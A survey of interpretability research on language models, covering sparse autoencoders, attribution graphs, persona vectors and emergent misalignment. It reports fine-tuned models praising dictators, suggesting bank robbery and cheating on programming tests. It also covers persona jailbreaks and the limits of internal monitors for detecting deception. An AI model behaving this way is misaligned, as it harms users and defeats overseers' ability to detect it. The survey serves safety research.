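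Across nine dictionaries trained with different random seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The latent paired with it in another dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses many interpretable latents that another run would find. It also misses features too rare for any run to learn.

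The amount of agreement depends on the autoencoder's design, its size and how long it is trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90 percent of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older design with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also got more agreement from that design than from the newer TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it, which is hard to reconcile with the strong feature hypothesis. Lewis Smith noted that this hypothesis seems to predict that wide enough autoencoders will converge.

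The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from the percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated each latent's chance of reappearing in an independently trained dictionary. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

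Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable latents are more than noise. In an artificial test with known features, autoencoders recovered the right low-dimensional spaces but learned different directions within them, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. This is reassuring about what a dictionary captures on average, but less so about rare dangers, which have little effect on averages.

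### Latents made of other latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of atomic units, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by "stitching", or moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

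These experiments mostly used one layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On texts containing the phrase, the smaller dictionary's error rose by about twice as much as the larger one's. Smaller dictionaries therefore leave out some information entirely and describe some things more coarsely.

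A larger dictionary fills some of these gaps, but it also creates latents that are combinations of others. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

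The parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the same size as the meta-SAE. Larger dictionaries combine these parts because of the sparsity penalty, as in Smith's example of colours and shapes. Using one latent for "Einstein" incurs a smaller penalty than using several for Einstein's attributes. A small dictionary therefore misses some features, while a large one contains latents that can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

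Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no dictionary close to the size of Sonnet's. Their meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that its listed parts don't. They are unsure whether canonical units exist that another method could find.

### The word "short"

The sparsity penalty also causes feature absorption, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a general one on cases the general one should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept for which the correct answer is always known. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the latent whose direction was most similar to the probe's.

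One latent appeared to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A latent specific to "short" was active instead. Its component along the S probe's direction was about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

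Chanin and colleagues then removed the "short" latent's contribution, which affected the model's choice of first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they deleted the S component from the latent's direction beforehand, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was using the information that "short" starts with S, and the dictionary had stored that information in the "short" latent.

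A small calculation shows why training favours absorption. Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *c* the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation for "short" contains both:

$$x = p + c = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Two separate latents rebuild *x* with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along the combined direction also rebuilds it perfectly, but with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. The encoder can keep the S latent at zero on "short" by using the weights *p* − *c*, which give 1 for other words starting with S and (*p* + *c*)·(*p* − *c*) = 0 for "short".

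In an artificial test by Chanin and colleagues, the autoencoder recovered all four known features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only if another did. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Newer designs arrange latents in a hierarchy to try to let general and specific ones be active together. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes one such design and still uses the first-letter task to measure absorption.

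No dictionary in the study matched the linear probes at identifying first letters. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples of this concept and the dictionaries were trained without labels. But an operator who wants to monitor a known concept can usually collect labelled examples.

### Good scores for an untrained model

Since nobody can read millions of latents, researchers usually rely on automated interpretability scores. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation of it. The same model or another one then tries to identify, from the explanation, where the latent is active in other texts.

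In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, the latents scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as latents from the trained models. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones.

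The test doesn't give everything a high score. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so that a word had a different representation every time it appeared. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because text already has structure. Each word appears only occasionally, and the network gives it the same starting vector every time. Multiplying these vectors by a random matrix changes them, but the results are still sums of the same sparse components. An autoencoder can then learn a latent for a word such as "sugar", and a language model can explain it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one token or a few, however deep the layer. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would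 expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

The experiment shows that a high average score is not good evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. It does not show that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more than dictionaries for random ones, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this. The scores measure whether an explanation fits the texts that activate a latent, not whether the model uses the latent. Experiments such as clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent can test whether the model uses it.

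### The part that dictionaries fail to rebuild

Even if every latent were faithful, a dictionary would still leave part of each activation unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error, the activation minus its reconstruction. They call all of it dark matter, whereas Olah used the term for rare features. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its norm, or length, so the error is not purely random noise.

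Across models, layers and dictionaries, the formula explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vector, and between 70 and 95 percent of the variance in its squared length. Predicting the length makes it possible to tell in advance which tokens a dictionary will handle badly, and larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. The formula's ability to predict part of the vector itself suggests that the error comes mostly from whole groups of directions missing from the dictionary. Some of these are probably features it has not learned yet, because the predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow.

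In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the part of the error that no linear formula predicts stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active latents per token stayed the same. In some other layers it fell slightly. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were less interpretable. A stronger encoder, which Bricken and colleagues had deliberately avoided, hardly reduced the nonlinear part.

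If this pattern continues, making dictionaries larger will never bring the error to zero. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part contains few undiscovered linear features and may partly consist of nonlinear functions of features. Some of it could come from the autoencoder, since the error depends on the autoencoder's output as well as on the activation. The model needs the nonlinear part whatever its source, since adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

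### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

The best answer to these doubts came from two Anthropic papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a way to follow a model's computation through interpretable parts, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model gets from there to the next point. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can help predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers.

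Ameisen and colleagues then replaced a model's MLPs with these latents. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, excluding those where the original predicted the next token with high confidence. This was too low for the replacement to stand in for the model, so for each prompt they added back the difference between the original and the replacement at every step, as "error nodes". They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

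With these corrections, the calculation gives exactly the original output for that prompt. One latent's direct influence on another is its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these influences, from the words of the prompt to the output. Such graphs can have millions of connections, so the team kept only the most important parts, typically losing nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

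Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and these combine with latents for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with latents for California, it answered "Sacramento". These results would be unlikely if the Texas step existed only in the transcoder.

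The method can also reveal things that researchers did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in a rhyming poem, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had begun the line that would end in "rabbit". They had expected Haiku to improvise each rhyme at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit".

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe how other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. It may also have practical uses. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* reports that a classifier trained on the structure of attribution graphs could detect errors in a model's reasoning, and that changing particular latents corrected faulty reasoning. The signs of error differed between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on one kind might not work on another.

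### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these accounts capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is the error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. Error nodes can be a much bigger problem on unusual prompts, which people who attack models choose on purpose. Haiku refused a request to write a program that searches for passwords, even though scrambled spelling and capitals disguised the request. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

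Copying the attention patterns hides other steps. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a latent that marks text following a "B". It didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through attention.

Even a graph without error nodes might describe the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model that computes simple logic and whose steps are known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. The usual sparsity penalties can encourage this, as they can encourage absorption. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had already measured part of the problem. When they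 changed a latent, the effects one layer later were fairly similar in the corrected replacement and the original model, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

### From one prompt to the whole model

Elhage and colleagues hoped to support the safety claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, whatever the input. An attribution graph covers only one input, so an investigator would have to read the weights between latents directly, since those are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues managed this for the addition of small numbers, where a latent for "6 + 9" feeds one for answers ending in 5. Elsewhere they mostly found the connections hard to understand.

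Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, think one cause may be the fundamental obstacle. When features are in superposition, the weights between them overlap too. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane give a simple example. Suppose that a model only needs to pass each feature on unchanged. The ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the others. But the features share two dimensions, so the actual weights are the dot products of their directions:

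$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The values of −0.5 are interference weights, which connect unrelated features only because their directions overlap. On any one prompt, nearly all latents are inactive, so their weights contribute nothing and the attribution graph stays manageable. An analysis of the whole model can't leave out inactive latents in this way, and 30 million latents form about 450 trillion pairs.

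Real weights and interference weights can be the same size, so ignoring small weights doesn't separate them. Olah and colleagues can separate them in a toy model by removing each weight and checking whether the model gets worse, but doing this for every pair in a large model would take far too much computation. A less demanding method keeps the weights between latents that are often active together. It misses cases where one latent consistently prevents another from activating, and this kind of inhibition could be what a safety investigator needs to see.

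It is also unclear whether interference weights are safe to ignore. They affect the model's behaviour, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think interference weights likely matter much less for alignment than real ones, but they aren't fully convinced, and they describe the note as very preliminary.

### Several maps of one country

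Two dictionaries with different latents may both describe the same activations correctly, just as a road map and a geological map can both be accurate about the same country. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret much of the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds this way. Paulo and Belrose also regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

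This defence works well for claims that something exists. The Texas latents helped Lindsey and colleagues predict what Haiku would do after a change, and the prediction would be just as correct if another training run had divided Texas into different latents. The defence also covers concept directions, since nobody presents a concept direction as part of a unique list. Some researchers prefer to avoid choosing a map by reading the model's neurons directly, because retraining an autoencoder doesn't change them.

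The defence fails for claims that something is absent. If a dictionary has no latent for deception, that doesn't show that the model has no representation of it. Another seed might have produced such a latent, or the information might be spread over several latents with harmless labels. Training more dictionaries would help with the choice of seed, but much less with absorption or reconstruction error, because the dictionaries would all have a similar sparsity penalty and tend to fail on the same tokens.

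Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their own method found no problem in a model, that would probably justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. As with an inactive "deception" latent, the size of the update depends on how often the method would find a real problem, which nobody has measured.

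## Character traits and emergent misalignment, studied by both routes

An operator may only want to know whether a model is becoming malicious or too eager to please. This is a much smaller task than listing everything the model represents, and concept directions have achieved some of their best results on it. Researchers have used both directions and dictionaries to explain a failure called emergent misalignment, so the two methods can be compared fairly directly.

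### From a description to a persona vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions automated the search for a character trait's direction. They tried the method on evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) and hallucination (making facts up), using the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A news article, *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, and a later adaptation of the method, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), describe the steps:

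1. A person supplies the trait's name and a short description. For evil, the description mentions clear, harmful intent toward others.
2. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One pair is "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". Claude also writes 40 questions that might bring out the trait, half for building the vector and half for testing it.
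3. The target model answers each question ten times under each system prompt. With 20 questions and five pairs of prompts, this gives 1,000 answers on each side.
4. A judge model discards answers that don't fit their prompt, such as a kind answer from the "evil AI".
5. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the residual stream over the answer's tokens at one layer. The persona vector is the difference of means between the two sides.

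Like any difference of means, the vector also includes whatever always accompanies the trait in these answers, such as a theatrical tone the model adopts when it plays a villain.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied a version of the method to saved copies of OLMo-3 7B from different stages of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They could extract working vectors after 0.22 percent of that phase. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The chat model therefore inherits an "evil" direction from pretraining rather than acquiring it in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

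### Monitoring, prevention and screening

Chen and colleagues first used the vectors to predict behaviour. They took the activation at the last token of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared it with the persona vector. The more similar the two were, the more strongly the answer tended to show the trait. But as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Chen and colleagues also reported that this correlation came mostly from differences between types of prompt and was weaker within a single type. The comparison is therefore better at detecting that a prompt asks the model to play a villain than at predicting which of two similar prompts will produce a worse answer.

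Subtracting a persona vector while the model writes reduced the trait, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Steering is also sometimes not much better than prompting. In *PERSONA* (2026), Llama-3-8B had a mean score of 8.93 on a personality benchmark when steered with vectors made by the same kind of pipeline, compared with 8.39 when given a simple prompt.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and removing it before deployment. They call this preventative steering. Suppose fine-tuning on flattering answers would raise a model's average reading along the sycophancy direction from 2 to 5. Adding 3 units throughout training already brings the reading to 5, so training does little to change the weights in ways that would raise it further. Removing the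 3 units afterwards returns the reading to 2. In the experiments, this method reduced the trait without lowering the MMLU score, although adding the vector at only one layer didn't always work.

It matters whether a model is steered toward or away from a trait during fine-tuning. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a bad persona during fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 51 percent. They suggest that training overcompensated for the steering, which was then removed at deployment. They ran each condition only once.

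Developers can also use the vectors to screen a dataset before training on it. For each of eight fine-tuning datasets, Chen and colleagues had the original model write answers to the dataset's prompts. They subtracted the model's average activation on those answers from its average activation on the dataset's answers, and compared the difference with the persona vector. The closer the match, the more fine-tuning on the dataset increased the trait. A developer can run the same calculation on single examples and remove those that match the vector most closely.

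### One axis among hundreds of characters

A persona vector measures one chosen trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's whole range of characters is organized, and where its usual character, the helpful Assistant, lies in that range. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and collected 1,200 answers in each role from each of three models. They used a judge model to remove answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations on the rest to get a vector for each role. Next they looked for the directions along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, the direction with the most variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as evaluators and consultants. Activations on the models' ordinary answers lay almost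 at the consultants' end of this direction, but near the middle of the other directions.

The Assistant Axis can therefore be defined more simply as the average activation on the model's ordinary answers minus the average of the role vectors, which is again a difference of means. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first direction.

Steering the models slightly away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded between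 65 and 89 percent of the time.

Models also move along the axis without being steered. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading along the axis. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, they change each activation *h* as follows:

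$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the minimum for "activation capping" is 4, an activation that measures 2.5 along the axis is raised by 1.5, and one that measures 6 is unchanged. Ordinary steering would shift both. Capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. With capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion when they replayed the conversation about consciousness.

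The axis measures distance from the Assistant, not harmfulness. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far away, but only "demon" makes harmful answers much more likely. Across conversations, a model's position after one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers on the next. Lu and colleagues also think that treating the Assistant as a single linear direction is probably a simplification.

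### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a failure in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task makes it misbehave on subjects the training didn't cover. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. According to Nadaf's summary, 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 percent of its answers to a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

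In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent. Subtracting these latents' directions from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

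The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play one. Several of the other latents responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. This suggested that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of them malicious or sarcastic, and that making such a character more active is an easy way to predict bad car advice. The more active character would also change the model's answers on other subjects, such as banks.

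The toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. Its activation rose even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the same misalignment evaluation but did worse on separate tests of deception.

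OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation had fallen. The largest fall was in a latent for clear, practical explanation, which is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought every misaligned model below 1 percent misalignment. Suppressing latents of this kind in the original model had much less effect. This fits the angel and demon account, in which leaving the Assistant persona makes bad behaviour possible but something else has to cause it.

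### The same failure as one direction

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction for misalignment without using a dictionary. They sorted the answers of a model that fine-tuning had made misaligned into misaligned and aligned ones, then subtracted the average activation on the aligned answers from the average on the misaligned ones. Adding this direction to a well-behaved model's activations made the model misaligned.

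Nadaf reports that removing the direction worked even better. When Soligo and colleagues removed it at every layer, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from models misaligned through other data and fine-tuning set-ups eliminated 90 percent of the misalignment in one case and 78 percent in another. Directions computed separately from different fine-tuned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 at nearly every layer. But all these models started from the same original, so the result doesn't show that unrelated models share a direction.

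### What each route had to know

| Work | Needed beforehand | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A written description of the trait | One direction per trait |
| Soligo and colleagues | A misaligned model and a judge to sort its answers | One direction for misalignment in general |
| Wang and colleagues | The model before and after fine-tuning, prompts that reveal the problem, a judge and a large dictionary | Ten latents, each with its own interpretation |

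The dictionary required by far the most resources, since training it took 136 billion tokens of text, but it revealed the role of sarcasm without anyone having to guess it beforehand. Soligo and colleagues' direction works very well for controlling the behaviour, but its meaning comes from how the judge sorted the model's answers. It shows that bad medical advice and bad financial advice change a model in the same way, but not what that change is. Wang and colleagues say the dictionary helped them make progress faster than simpler direction-based methods, though they give no measured comparison.

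Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After training on bad answers, the model sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", so a reader could have formed the persona hypothesis from that text without the dictionary.

Concept directions can test the hypothesis once somebody has proposed it. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers preceded by system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then built a small set of directions from the differences in its activations. This required no misaligned model. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45 percent of its answers misaligned, while random directions had no such effect.

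However, directions found without a misaligned model seem to be less effective at correcting misalignment. Removing Nadaf's direction from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for an honesty direction taken from the original Llama 3.3 70B. Adding it to a misaligned version of the model reduced misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the steering method. These studies used different models and judges, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it makes sense that an operator who can study the actual failure would find a better direction for correcting it.

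The dictionary search also relied on knowing the failure. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents on prompts chosen to reveal misalignment, then tested them by measuring misalignment. They partly relaxed this by ranking the latents on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, but a person would then have to recognize them. For example, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers took the 200 latents that rose most for each subject and picked out by hand those whose explanations mentioned such things as jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. Selecting by hand could miss a latent that is on the list but matters for a reason nobody expects.

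Ranking latents by how much their activation changes may miss the ones that cause the behaviour, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) note in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They instead took good and bad answers by one model to the same prompts, and estimated how much each latent had contributed to the bad ones. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 whose activation had changed most. Steering with the top one, for provocative and extreme language, raised misalignment by 53 percent. The same latent also ranked first in a separate study of a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Like Soligo and colleagues' method, this version of the dictionary method starts from a misaligned model and answers sorted into good and bad.

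Repairing a misaligned model may not require either method. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on a little over a hundred examples of secure code, and its misalignment fell to 0.1 percent. The better argument for examining a model's internals is that doing so gave early warning of misalignment when 5 percent of the training data was bad and the ordinary evaluation still detected none.

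### What one direction leaves out

A persona vector can represent more than the trait it is named after. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares persona vectors with the entries of a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once. The "evil" vector resembled entries for violence, manipulation and prompts designed to make a model misbehave. The "evil" and "hallucinating" vectors also shared an entry for elaborate, dramatic prose, which suggests that both partly represent playing a role. Subtracting the "evil" vector may therefore also make the model worse at writing drama.

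No single entry matched any of the vectors well. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38, for sycophancy, which means that the entry accounts for only about 14 percent of the vector's squared length. This doesn't prove that the model builds sycophancy out of parts, because a dictionary can split a property into several entries even when the model represents it as one, as happens with words that start with S. Investigators can still use the entries as possible components to check.

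Sparse autoencoder latents separate kinds of misbehaviour that a single score combines. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent produced factual errors. Models trained on insecure code tended to talk about control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful recommendations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also criticises the use of a single misalignment rate and measures eight behaviours separately. Soligo and colleagues found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment too, but this approach requires researchers to decide in advance which kinds to look for.

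Traits also overlap, and Chen and colleagues found that negative ones tend to rise and fall together. If the directions for evil and sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of one would raise the reading on the other by 2, so evil might set off an alarm for sycophancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a way to study combinations of 53 traits by steering a model with two persona vectors at once and classifying the joint result for each pair. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters too, because different ways of eliciting "evil" all gave vectors that worked, but each brought out a different side of it.

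The persona explanation is still in dispute, and Nadaf describes two alternatives. One is that training on a narrow task strengthens harmful features that happen to lie close in superposition to the features relevant to that task. The other is that fine-tuning makes the model follow instructions more readily and interpret its prompts as having hostile intent. In Nadaf's strongest evidence for a persona, removing the persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data. The result is therefore consistent with removing either a malicious character or the model's ability to represent one.

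A model may also have other ways to produce a trait besides the direction found to produce it. When Chen and colleagues penalized any change along a trait's direction during fine-tuning, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a similar result for several forms of sycophancy. Adding a few directions to a neutral model reproduced most of the behaviour, up to 98 percent for one form, but removing the same directions from a sycophantic model changed its behaviour by less than 7 percent.

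## One steering vector that produces four behaviours

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each of the two conditions in Chris Olah's definition of a linear representation. The first condition is that scaling a vector scales the intensity of its concept, so doubling the strength of a sycophancy vector should make a model more sycophantic. The second is that adding vectors combines their concepts, so adding an "evil" vector as well should produce some of both traits. Hewitt used common language models and ordinary steering goals, whereas many earlier counterexamples came from toy networks.

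### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Hewitt found one direction *v* and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁*v* to the model's activations steered it toward the first task alone, adding α₂*v* steered it toward the second alone, and so on. One task was negative sentiment. When asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, the steered model should write something that another language model classifies as negative. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work, but ordinary answers already tend to be slightly positive.

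In the second experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt didn't compute these vectors from average activations. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks, adjusted the numbers in each vector to improve a score with two parts. For one vector and one task, a score of this kind has the general form

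$$\text{loss}(v) = -\log p_v(y \mid x) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is an answer that shows the wanted behaviour, and *p*ᵥ is the probability the steered model assigns to that answer. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the steered model's predictions have moved from the original's, and β sets the weight of this term. The first term favours vectors that produce the behaviour, and the second penalizes unnecessary changes to the model's predictions. To produce all four behaviours, the same *v* has to work for every task when multiplied by that task's strength. The model's weights stay fixed, so the vector can only use what the model already computes.

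### How a network can do this

Very little machinery is needed. Let *t* be the strength at which someone adds a direction, and suppose that a later layer combines three neurons that read it:

$$b(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t-3)$$

This is zero up to *t* = 1, rises to 1 at *t* = 2, falls back to zero at *t* = 3 and stays there. Three more neurons with thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 give a second bump that peaks at *t* = 4. If the first bump makes gloomy words more likely and the second makes rhyming words more likely, the same direction produces gloomy text at strength 2 and rhyming text at strength 4, with neither effect at 3.

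Adding two directions together can also have an effect that neither has alone. Let *a* and *b* be the readings along two perpendicular directions, and consider three neurons that compute ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*) and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). If both readings start at zero, adding one unit of the first direction activates only the first neuron, and adding one unit of the second activates only the second. Adding both activates only the third neuron.

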